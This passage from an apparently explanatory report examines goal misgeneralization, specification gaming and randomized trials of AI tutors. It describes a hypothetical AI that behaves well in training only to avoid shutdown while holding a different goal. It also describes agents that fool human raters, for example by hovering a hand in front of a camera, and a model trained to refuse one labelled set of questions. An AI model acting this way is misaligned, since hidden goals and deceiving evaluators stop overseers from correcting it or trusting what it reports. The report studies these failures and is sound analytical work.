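The formula is of little direct use outside such toy worlds, because the sums quickly become too large to calculate and nobody knows what weights to give to every goal a system might have. The resulting probability also depends on those weights, which is why Orseau and colleagues call it subjective. The formula does make clear that attributing a goal to a system means claiming that the goal predicts the system's actions better than a list of its reactions would.

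### Correct feedback and surviving capability

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that covers any learning system. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs if, in the new setting, three things are true:

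- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

They also require that the model received correct feedback during training. If the feedback itself rewarded the wrong thing, the failure is specification gaming.

The definition of goal misgeneralization excludes systems that lose their capabilities. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training it often had a partner that visited them in the right order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure. When they gave it a partner that took a wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them.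 Its competence made the outcome worse, because it scored well below zero when doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1.

Shah and colleagues also give an example with a language model, Gopher, and no reinforcement learning. In place of training data, they put ten correct dialogues in its prompt. In each, a user asks for the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as *j* + *o* − 6, and the computer asks for the value of each unknown before giving the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns properly. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it responded "What's 6?", and when the user replied 6, it gave the right answer, 8. The prompt had instructed it to give the value once all the variables were known. Its behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering, which had been right in all ten dialogues.

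### Four questions for a field case

The two definitions together give four questions to ask about any failure in a clinic, field or school.

1. Did competence survive the shift?
2. Was the training feedback correct?
3. Does one unintended goal predict the behaviour across varied inputs?
4. Could the system have done the intended thing?

A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the system remained competent in deployment, was capable of the intended task, received correct feedback in training, and behaved as a single goal would predict. If the system lost its competence or was never capable of the task, it is a capability failure. If the feedback was wrong, the fault lies in the objective or the labels. If no single goal predicts the behaviour, attributing a goal to the system adds nothing to a description of its errors.

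Answering the first question requires a measure of competence other than the score that fell. In CoinRun, the researchers could count how often the agent reached the end of the level alive. People sometimes skip this step. For example, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case of goal misgeneralization in which an agent learned to cross a grid with a patch of lava and a goal that was always in the top right corner. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. An agent with a misgeneralized goal would still have reached the top right corner, so this is a capability failure by both definitions.

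To answer the second question, one can score the failed cases on the training objective. Langosco and colleagues note that a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on its own training reward, whereas a system that exploits a badly specified reward scores highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems exploited a reward in this way: feedback on their answers made them better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them more accurate.

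Often nobody knows what feedback a system received in training. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. It may have learned from harmless questions to be informative, then answered harmful ones the same way. But the developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have rewarded such advice. Shah and colleagues do not decide whether this was goal misgeneralization. The same problem will arise with any product whose developer keeps its training data private.

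Correct feedback can also fail to specify what the designers intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training did not distinguish between the two.

The third question guards against inventing a goal after the fact. A single error is compatible with dozens of goals, so an investigator should name one and then test it on inputs where it would produce different behavior from the others, as in the test with the permeable wall. Shah and colleagues did the same for Gopher by varying the number of unknowns from zero to three. A press report of one bad answer cannot provide this evidence, and neither can most field studies, because they record only the cases that happened to come up.

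The fourth question, whether the system was capable of the intended behaviour, comes from Shah and colleagues, who added it to the earlier definition. Gopher could add 6 and 2, since it did so one turn later. But a model cannot detect a disease that leaves no mark on the image, and it would be odd to blame its goal for missing one. In the field, the best evidence that a system was capable is usually that it was easy to fix. If a little further training on local cases restores the intended behaviour, the system already had most of what it needed.

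### The hardest case: a classifier that reads the background

Noyan's eight-pixel model relied on the background, but no one has proven that ordinary crop disease models do. Suppose an ordinary model has learned to name the disease that goes with the colour of the background sheet. The experts' labels were correct, so the answer to the second question is yes. The answers to the others depend on what kind of new photograph the model receives.

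If someone swaps the sheets, the model will label every leaf by its new background. One rule predicts all these answers, so the answer to the third question is also yes, and the model still distinguishes the sheets as well as it did before. A farmer's photograph contains no sheet, so the rule makes no clear prediction, and the model's answers may depend on whatever patch of soil or sky happens to resemble one. The model then looks broken. The well-known drop in accuracy from 99% to 31% on outside photographs would therefore be poor evidence of goal misgeneralization, even if the model had relied entirely on the background, unless its errors followed the colours behind the leaves.

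The answer to the fourth question is also clearer for laboratory photographs than for field photographs. The network that Molhi and colleagues trained on mixed backgrounds could recognize leaves without any background after at most ten more passes through the images. A simpler network trained from scratch reached only about 81% on ordinary images. If quick tuning is the standard for capability, such a classifier can classify laboratory photographs by the leaf itself. Whether it can do so in a field is much less clear, since Mohanty and colleagues' model did badly on outside photographs even after training on leaves alone.

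The classifier on swapped sheets is the version worth arguing about. Shah and colleagues would count it as goal misgeneralization. Their examples include several image classifiers, one of which learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. The intended goal was to detect wolves, the misgeneralized goal was to detect snow, and the capability that survived was detecting features in images. Their definition does not mention actions over time. It requires only that the behaviour can be viewed as performing some other task well, and the classifier does perform one well.

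On this view, a classifier could still count as having a goal even though it only reacts to its input. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network is also purely reactive, since it proposes a move for each position without any search. Describing it mechanically would take a huge list of numbers, but its moves can be predicted from a short description of its goal, which is to win at Go.

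The objection is that attributing a goal to the leaf classifier does not help predict its answers. A classifier gives one answer per photograph, and its answer has no effect on which photograph comes next, so any labelling rule can be rewritten as a goal. The rule "answer *f*(*x*) for image *x*" becomes the goal "earn a point for answering *f*(*x*)". Both descriptions predict the same answers and are equally long, so p_agt and p_dev differ only if the observer gave the two descriptions different weights in advance. Orseau and colleagues make much the same point about a thermostat, which is about equally simple to describe as a reactive device or as an agent that keeps a room near a set temperature.

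The CoinRun agent is different because its goal summarizes many actions. "Go right" explains why it jumps in one place and waits in another, even on new levels. "Report the colour of the sheet" does not summarize a range of actions in this way. Counting feature detection as the capability that survives also creates a problem, because almost every image classifier can still detect features after almost any shift. The answer to the first question would then almost never be no, and we could not distinguish classifiers that lose skill from those that misdirect it. Langosco and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples.

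The objection seems stronger. A classifier that reads the background technically meets the broader definition when the sheets are swapped, but calling its rule a goal adds no predictions to those that follow from calling it a shortcut. The main reason to worry about goal misgeneralization is that a capable agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes, whereas this classifier can only name the wrong disease. Its failure does share a cause with the CoinRun agent's, since in both cases an easier rule fit the training data as well as the intended one.

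### Goals in behaviour and goals inside the system

Both definitions are behavioural. Shah and colleagues state that a model need not contain a representation of a goal or a desire to pursue it. Under an internal definition, a system has a goal only if something inside it represents an outcome and helps to select its actions. The leaf classifier would almost certainly fail that test. The result for the CoinRun agent would be uncertain. Its reward estimate favoured the wall while the agent ran through it, so one would first have to decide which part of the network to examine.

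The choice matters most for predicting what a system will do in untested situations. Shah and colleagues imagine two highly capable systems that behave identically throughout training. One does the task because that is its goal, while the other has a different goal and behaves well only because it knows its developers would otherwise shut it down. Nobody could distinguish the two from their behaviour in training, so anyone worried about the second system needs evidence about its internal workings.

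Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to gather both kinds of evidence. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes one step at a time. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if it was heading for the goal square. But keys also affected its route. In a maze with no door to unlock, it picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key about two thirds of the time.

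From behaviour alone, this could be a second goal or simple distraction. Arghal and colleagues therefore used probes, small models trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves broadly agreed with that map. This helps to tell whether a wrong move comes from a mistaken picture of the maze or a different goal. If the move would be sensible on the agent's inaccurate map, there is no need to attribute a different goal to the agent.

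Investigators of field failures can rarely look inside the model, because vendors seldom give clinics that access and most field records contain only inputs, outputs and what people did next. The four questions are therefore about behaviour, and answering yes to all of them would not show whether the system represents a goal.

### Laboratory work in 2025 and 2026

Experiments in CoinRun showed that goal misgeneralization can happen. Later work has studied when to expect it and how training might prevent it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general result for the simplest case. Suppose two objectives have the same best policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is best for the second objective does very badly on the first. Then there is an agent that is capable everywhere, looks perfect in training and pursues the second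 objective. A training process that guarantees only capability and good training performance could return that agent, though the result does not establish how likely this is.

#### Training on the worst cases

In practice, a few training cases usually do separate the two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many are enough. Let α be the share of training levels on which the intended goal and the proxy goal substituted for it call for different behaviour, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on these levels and nothing on the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within ε of it, it may stop at the proxy policy when α is no larger than ε. The same policy can fail almost every time in use,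 where the two goals may call for different behaviour on nearly all levels.

Their remedy is to train the policy to minimize regret, which is the best possible reward on a level minus the reward the policy earns there. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose average regret is smallest on the worst possible mix of levels. A policy that acts optimally on every level has zero regret, so the minimum is zero, and a policy within ε of it has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels. Rare levels can now have a large effect on training, because an adversary, a second process that selects the training levels, picks the ones where the policy's regret is highest.

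Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. In another, the cheese is nearly always on a dish, and in the third the mouse collects keys to open chests. Ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy unless it differed from the true goal in at least about 10% of levels in the corner and chest games, or about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The most advanced one, which calculated the best possible reward by solving each maze, worked in all three games at every nonzero share they tested, down to 0.001%.

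That method requires developers to know the best possible reward, and they usually do not. When the method had to estimate that reward from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest game. It also requires developers to produce the separating cases and score them correctly. A computer can instantly generate a maze with the cheese in a new place, but for a crop disease model, somebody has to find a blighted leaf, photograph it against an unusual background and get an expert to diagnose it. The work of collecting cases would therefore limit the method long before the mathematics did.

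#### Which goals an agent learns

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether one can predict an agent's unintended goal. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, and then trained some of the agents again with another object. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, running it 100 times for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Most pairs were unlike anything in the agent's training.

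The agents' choices were surprisingly predictable. For each agent, Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give every object a score, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. About 90% of these predictions were correct. Agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded.

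A simple model of the training process could predict much of this. It represents an agent's preferences with ten numbers, compared with the network's 4.8 million, and calculates how each stage of training should change those ten. Brown and Young fitted the model to agents trained in one stage, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order mattered less than some of their individual examples suggest.

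These results bear on the third question. An unintended goal may be a set of graded preferences. For example, an agent that chases anything cross-shaped may still prefer a red cross to a black one. A field investigator who tests only one sharply defined alternative goal could wrongly conclude that the behaviour has no pattern. But all 298 agents in the study used the same type of network in the same kind of maze, and they differ greatly from a language model that advises nurses.

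#### Training that switches behaviour off

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a language model that fails. They put a label, A or B, in front of each of a set of school-level science questions, then trained a small model on 1,500 sample answers in two personas. "Alice" answered questions with label A correctly and refused those with label B, and "Bob" did the reverse. After this stage, the model answered as each persona about half the time.

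Next they applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, although the questions were the same. Training on label B had the opposite effect. In a further experiment that used years as labels, training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved the model on each year in turn, but it still refused every question labeled 2027.

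The model clearly kept its knowledge, one rule predicts its refusals, and it could have answered. The feedback is harder to judge. The rewards in the second stage were correct, but in the first stage the researchers had deliberately taught the model to refuse. A company that adapts another developer's model for clinics is in a similar position, since its own feedback may be correct while the earlier developer's was not. The second question therefore has to cover every stage of training. Barzdukas and colleagues do not expect natural failures to look much like this one. Their experiment shows that rewarding good behaviour on one set of tasks can remove it from another, but it does not measure how often that happens.

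#### Comfort in place of advice

In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) study goal displacement, a failure that sounds similar and is closer to what people ask of chatbots. For example, a person who has lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first, and the model responds with sympathy and hardly any practical steps. To detect this, raters ignore the purely supportive sentences in an answer and judge whether the rest would still help.

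They wrote 230 scenarios on subjects such as health, money and housing, and scored 4,134 answers from 18 models. In 130 of the scenarios, the person's situation included a hard constraint that made the obvious answer wrong. Five models, including GPT-5.4, gave no displaced answers to these, while Llama 3 8B, a small older model, gave them 37.7% of the time. Models that people rated more highly in general use tended to do better, with exceptions such as GPT-4o at 17.0%. In a separate set of scenarios, the person wanted only sympathy. The typical failure there was offering unrequested solutions, which reached a rate of 41.9% in one small model and still occurred in stronger ones.

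Ariel and Laban distinguish displacement, which requires no distribution shift, from goal misgeneralization. They suggest that surface features of the question, such as signs of distress, lead the model to put comfort ahead of help. The answer to the first and fourth questions would often be yes, since GPT-4o-mini displaced 52.3% of answers when there was a constraint but no distress, and only 12.3% when there were both. A general inability to give practical advice would not easily explain this difference.

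The second question is again the doubtful one, because human raters might have rewarded warmth during training. The available evidence, which comes from one family of models, suggests otherwise. Ariel and Laban compared successive versions of OLMo-2, whose developers release the model from each stage of training. When a scenario combined distress with a constraint, displacement was 52.3% both before and after training on example answers, and it fell to 13.8% after training on preferences between answers. All the scenarios were in English, and many assumed American institutions, so the rates may be quite different for a farmer who writes in Swahili.

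## Specification gaming: tutors that raise practice scores but not learning

Specification gaming occurs when a system does well by its objective but fails the people who set it, because its training feedback rewarded the wrong thing. Schools are a good place to study it because a pupil's marks can rise without any learning. At a high school in Turkey, pupils with a chatbot solved more practice problems than other pupils, then did worse on an exam taken without the chatbot. Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on whose objective was wrong.

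### Objectives, measures and users

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. The agent earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised its bottom face, instead of performing the difficult task of picking it up and placing it on the blue one.

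The learning algorithm worked properly in this case, and the mistake was in the reward. Krakovna and colleagues warn that such mistakes matter more as algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

Chatbot developers cannot write a formula for a good answer, so they rely partly on people's judgements. This can go wrong in the same way. In another experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, people judged from a camera image whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The agent learned to fool them by hovering between the camera and the object.

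In both examples, the training objective was wrong. Two other problems can look much the same in a school's results:

- The school may judge a tool by the wrong measure. For example, it may keep a tutoring program because homework marks have risen. Those marks are a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome that matters. They can mislead the school even if the developer never trained the model to raise them.
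- The users may game the task themselves. Krakovna and colleagues mention a pupil who copies a classmate's homework to get the right answers, which requires no AI at all.

Fixing a wrong training objective requires retraining the model, fixing a wrong measure requires a better test, and reducing copying requires different rules or incentives. These problems can overlap. If a developer trained a tutor to raise homework marks, the school's poor measure would become the model's training objective.

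### A high school in Turkey

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils worked through practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

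The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in the help available during practice. The control group had their books and notes. The second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT, running on the language model GPT-4. The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a longer prompt containing the correct solution, a list of mistakes that teachers expected, and instructions to give hints but never the full solution.

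This table adds each chatbot's estimated effect to the control group's average score.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot (GPT Base) | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded chatbot (GPT Tutor) | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% relative to the control group, and the guarded one raised them by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group. Those who had used the guarded one scored about the same as the control group.

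The harm is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The 17% figure comes from an analysis that adjusts for pupils' earlier grades and other factors. The simpler, preregistered comparison of averages gives a fall of about 11%. The exam also came straight after practice, so the experiment does not show whether the difference lasted.

The pupils did not notice the harm. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam than the control group, and those with the guarded chatbot wrongly thought they had done better. When asked in a survey how much exam time they would give up for the chatbot's help, they offered nearly four minutes more than the control group, out of thirty.

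This school was not strictly a low-resource setting. About 77% of the pupils had two parents with college degrees, and 62% had private tutors. The researchers brought 52 laptops, extension cables and portable internet connections, and two technicians supported the sessions. The results are relevant to poorer schools because the same kind of chatbot is available there, but they do not show how pupils with fewer other sources of help would use it.

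### Wrong answers and copied answers

In the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers asked the plain chatbot "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its responses, and in 8% it used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake.

The tutor got some practice problems wrong, so it might have harmed pupils by teaching them wrong methods. If so, pupils should have done especially badly on the exam problems that matched those practice problems. Bastani and colleagues found that the wrong methods lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on scores for the matching exam problems.

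The researchers concluded that pupils mostly copied answers. The chatbot's arithmetic mistakes lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although pupils who were reading the working should have caught the arithmetic mistakes more easily. The pupils' messages also fit this explanation. With the plain chatbot, they most often opened by asking for the answer or pasting in the question. With the guarded chatbot, they sent more messages, and by the fourth session they most often opened with an attempted answer.

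There is good evidence that students copied, but it does not establish how much of the fall in exam scores copying caused. On problems that the plain chatbot always got right, the estimated fall was 3.5 percentage points, compared with 5.4 points overall, and the estimate was also consistent with no fall. Unlike the plain chatbot, the guarded one was given the right solution and told to withhold it, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of accuracy from the benefit of hints.

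Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023, but this may not help much. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by an estimated 36 percentage points on problems it always got right, about as much as the guarded version did. A more accurate chatbot would raise practice scores further and give pupils even more reason to copy from it.

### Who gamed what

The model's training may be at fault, because developers use human preference ratings to train it. People who ask for an answer usually prefer a response that contains it, and they rate the response before anyone can know how they will do in a later exam. Even a pupil who cared only about learning would be a poor judge, since the Turkish pupils could not tell that the plain chatbot had harmed their learning. A model trained on such ratings would learn to give answers where a good teacher would withhold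 them. It would still score well on its training objective, as expected in specification gaming.

The objection is that GPT-4 followed its prompt and its users' requests. The plain prompt included an instruction to tutor the pupil through solving the problem, but also the sentence "Please follow the student's instructions carefully." These instructions conflicted when a pupil asked for the answer. The researchers wanted this version to behave like ordinary ChatGPT, and it did. The same model typically withheld solutions when the longer prompt instructed it to, so it could still give hints after its training.

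The objection seems mostly right. The result can be explained without an unintended goal, so it gives no reason to suspect goal misgeneralization. A weaker form of the argument still holds, because training determines what a model does when its instructions conflict, and GPT-4 tended to give the answer. One could test this by removing the sentence about following the pupil's instructions and seeing whether the model still gave answers away. None of the three arms included this change, and outsiders cannot inspect the feedback OpenAI used in training.

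Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. One could extend the term to the prompt, and the plain prompt was clearly a bad specification for a school that wanted pupils to learn. But the fault would then be in a few sentences that a teacher could rewrite in an afternoon, a much smaller job than retraining the model.

The case that the pupils gamed the task is stronger. Practice scores counted towards their grades, and asking the tutor for the answer was the easiest way to raise those scores. Asking was allowed, so it was not cheating. The pupils also do not seem to have knowingly traded learning for marks, since the exam counted towards their grades too and they did not realize they were doing worse in it.

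Practice scores would also have misled the school. If it had looked only at them, it would have ranked the plain chatbot above books and notes, although pupils who used that chatbot did worse on the exam than those who used books and notes. It would also have concluded that the guarded chatbot more than doubled performance, although it made no detectable difference to what pupils could do alone. Practice scores are a reasonable proxy for learning when pupils have to do the work themselves, but they don't have to when a chatbot supplies the answers. A school can use a short quiz on paper to check whether practice scores reflect learning.

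### Trials in poorer schools

Three trials in West Africa found that pupils with AI tutors learned more. All three used tutors meant to guide pupils rather than simply give them answers. None included a plain chatbot for comparison, so the trials cannot show whether pupils there would have copied answers from one.

#### Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms at 12 government-supported schools. Half of the classrooms used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, in about half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The others had ordinary lessons. Because the tutor replaced part of normal teaching, extra time in class is unlikely to explain the result.

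Pupils in the Guided Learning classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher on the final test, after adjusting for their earlier scores. This would move a middle-ranked pupil to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. The report equates this eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that a typical year of school in poorer countries adds only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations.

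Stronger pupils gained more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, and about 0.06 for a pupil who started one below. An appendix reports a sharper split by grade, with a gain of about 0.35 in grade 8 and a loss of 0.08 in grade 7. The grade 7 result comes from only 16 classrooms, but it is a reason not to assume that the average gain applies to every class.

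The pupils' messages looked very different from those in Turkey. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, says that Google tuned Guided Learning to prioritize understanding over direct answers. Only 2.1% of its messages gave a direct solution, while 76.4% asked a question to help the pupil take the next step. Weighted by length, conversations in which pupils mainly wanted a solution fell from 25% of the total in the first week to 6% in the last, though Ghahramani gives 10% for the last week. These figures rely on a Gemini model's classifications, so they are weaker evidence than the test scores, which came from an outside company that did not know which pupils had used the tutor.

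#### Nigeria

In Benin City, pupils used Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot then running on GPT-4. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, invited first-year senior secondary pupils at nine public schools to sign up for after-school English sessions, then drew lots among those interested. The winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks.

The overall gain on the researchers' test was 0.31 standard deviations, but the test covered digital skills and knowledge of AI as well as English. The gain in English, the subject the programme was meant to teach, was 0.23. Pupils in the programme also scored 0.21 higher on the school's own end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had. This is reassuring, because a programme that taught only to the researchers' test would not be expected to raise scores on the school's exam.

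The comparison group had no after-school sessions. The trial therefore measures the effect of up to 18 extra hours of supervised English with a chatbot, and some of the gain might have come from the extra hours alone. The researchers would have needed a third group that spent the same time on English without the chatbot to isolate its contribution.

Many pupils also missed the final test. In the programme, 422 of 657 pupils (64%) took it, compared with 337 of 671 (50%) in the comparison group. The result understates the benefit if the programme kept weaker pupils from dropping out, and overstates it if the programme kept more motivated ones. De Simone and colleagues calculated how far uneven dropout could have shifted the estimates and found that the effects stayed positive. But when they left out the largest school, the overall gain fell from 0.31 to 0.16 and was only marginally significant.

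They also extrapolate to a full school year and predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, depending on attendance. This assumes that every additional session would help as much as the earlier ones, which six weeks of data cannot establish. Attendance could also easily get worse. Floods, teachers' strikes and after-school jobs kept pupils away even during the short pilot, according to a blog post by the World Bank team.

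#### Ghana

Rori is a mathematics tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp. It has more than 500 short lessons, and a pupil who struggles with a question gets a hint first and then a worked solution. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of Rori in schools run by Rising Academies, the network that created it. Pupils in five schools used Rori for two 30-minute sessions a week during study hall, while six other schools carried on as usual.

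Between February and August 2023, pupils given Rori improved by 5.13 questions on a 35-question test, and pupils without it improved by 2.12. The difference is 0.36 standard deviations, the largest effect in these trials. Rori cost about $5 per pupil per year.

This is also the weakest of the three trials. Of the 637 pupils who took the first test, 477 took the second. The Rori schools lost 30% of their pupils and the others lost 20%, and the pupils who left had started with lower scores. Henkel and colleagues argue that this would not affect the result, because they compared each remaining pupil's improvement. That holds only if the pupils who left would have improved as much as those who stayed. If weaker pupils benefit less, as they did in Sierra Leone, losing more of them from the Rori schools would inflate the effect.

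The small number of schools is a bigger problem. The researchers randomly assigned schools, but their statistical test treated the pupils as if they had been assigned individually. There are only 462 ways to choose five schools out of eleven, so a randomization test at the school level could not give a one-sided p-value below 1 in 462, or about 0.002, however well the Rori schools did. The paper reports a value below 0.001. With so few schools, one or two good head teachers in the Rori group could account for part of the difference.

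### A tutor that few pupils consulted

Preventing a chatbot from giving answers does not ensure that pupils will use it to learn. Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy, responds with hints and questions. Oreopoulos and Low tested it for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools (*One Click Away*, 2026). Pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy during their daily remedial sessions, with Khanmigo one click away. The comparison group had small-group teaching and other mathematics software.

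The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan emphasizes the larger estimate of 0.14 for a full year of active participation. Neither figure isolates the effect of the AI tutor, Khanmigo, because no group used Khan Academy without it. Earlier estimates of Khan Academy's effect without AI suggest similar gains per hour of practice, so Khanmigo may have added little.

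Almost every pupil (96%) tried the tutor at least once, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days. The typical pupil asked for help in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A school that judged the tutor by how many pupils had tried it would have overestimated its success.

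Use was even lower for a reading tutor that researchers tested in two American school districts. The goal was two 30-minute sessions a week, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). The LA School Report puts average use at about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other.

In Turkey, pupils sent more messages to the guarded chatbot than to the plain one, so the refusal to give answers may not be what keeps pupils from asking, although those who want only the answer have little reason to ask. The pupils' practice problems counted towards their grades, however, which may have given them a reason to keep asking. Oreopoulos and Low point to familiar barriers to use, such as habit and reluctance to ask for help. They also report that Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice.

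### What surrounded the model

The table puts the trials side by side. For Turkey, it converts the adjusted exam results into standard deviations.

| Trial | How the tutor handled answers | What the comparison group did | Effect on test scores (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, plain chatbot | Usually gave them on request | Same practice problems with books and notes | −0.19 |
| Turkey, guarded chatbot | Gave hints | Same practice problems with books and notes | −0.01 |
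| Ghana | Gave a hint, then a worked solution | Study hall without the tutor | 0.36 |
| Nigeria | Started from prompts asking it to tutor | No after-school sessions | 0.23 (English) |
| Sierra Leone | Mostly asked guiding questions | Ordinary mathematics lessons | 0.26 |
| Tennessee | Gave hints and asked questions | Small-group teaching and other software | 0.06 to 0.08 per year |

The effects depend heavily on what the comparison group was doing. In Turkey, the guarded chatbot was compared with an equal amount of practice, in a school where most pupils also had private tutors. In Nigeria, the comparison group had no session at all. In Sierra Leone, it had ordinary lessons, but the country is short of qualified teachers. A tutor of the same quality could plausibly produce a large gain in one of these places and none in another. The tests and subjects also differed, so the figures can't be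 used to rank the products.

The Nigerian result is also evidence that a chatbot trained to satisfy requests can still be fit for teaching. The Nigerian pupils used Copilot, a general-purpose product built on GPT-4, the model behind the plain chatbot in Turkey. Each session began with a prompt that asked Copilot to act as a tutor and adapt to the pupil's level. Teachers walked around the room to keep pupils on task, and after the chat the class discussed what it had learned.

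The programme in Sierra Leone gave teachers even more to do. They set the aims of each lesson, wrote the opening prompts, put pupils in pairs at a shared device, and led a discussion afterwards. One pupil typed while the other took notes, and they swapped roles each lesson. Google restricted the pupils' accounts to Guided Learning, so they could not switch to the ordinary chatbot for a quick answer. In Ghana, pupils worked alone and teachers were there mainly to solve technical problems. If the Ghanaian result holds up, a fixed sequence of lessons can replace some of what teachers did elsewhere.

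All three programmes set aside regular time for the tutor, had an adult in the room and covered material matched to a curriculum or learning standards. These conditions are not enough, because the Turkish classes with the plain chatbot had them too. Those classes lacked protection against copying, but students whose guarded chatbot had this protection still did no better than students with books and notes. None of the trials varied these features one at a time, so nobody knows which a school could drop.

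When a programme like this expands, the people who support the model are harder to supply than the model itself. In Sierra Leone, each of the 12 schools had a full-time monitor who charged the devices, fixed technical problems and recorded cancelled lessons. Teachers designed the lessons but did not have to keep the tablets working. A ministry that bought the same chatbot for every school would have to find people to do the monitors' job, or many of the lessons would not take place.

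## Answers without the missing facts: farm advice chatbots

A farmer's question, unlike an equation on a worksheet, usually leaves out facts that decide the right answer, such as how old the plants are, what the soil is like and which products the law allows. A chatbot that answers without these facts may give advice that is right for another farm but wrong for this one. In August 2026, news outlets reported that a farmer in eastern China had lost about 25 acres of sesame after following a chatbot's advice, although missing facts may not have been the main cause.

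### When an adviser should ask first

If a farmer's question leaves out facts that would change the advice, and more than one possibility is plausible, any adviser that answers from the question alone will be wrong on some farms, however much training it has had. The tuberculosis software that received an X-ray without the patient's age had the same problem, but a chatbot can ask the farmer for the missing facts.

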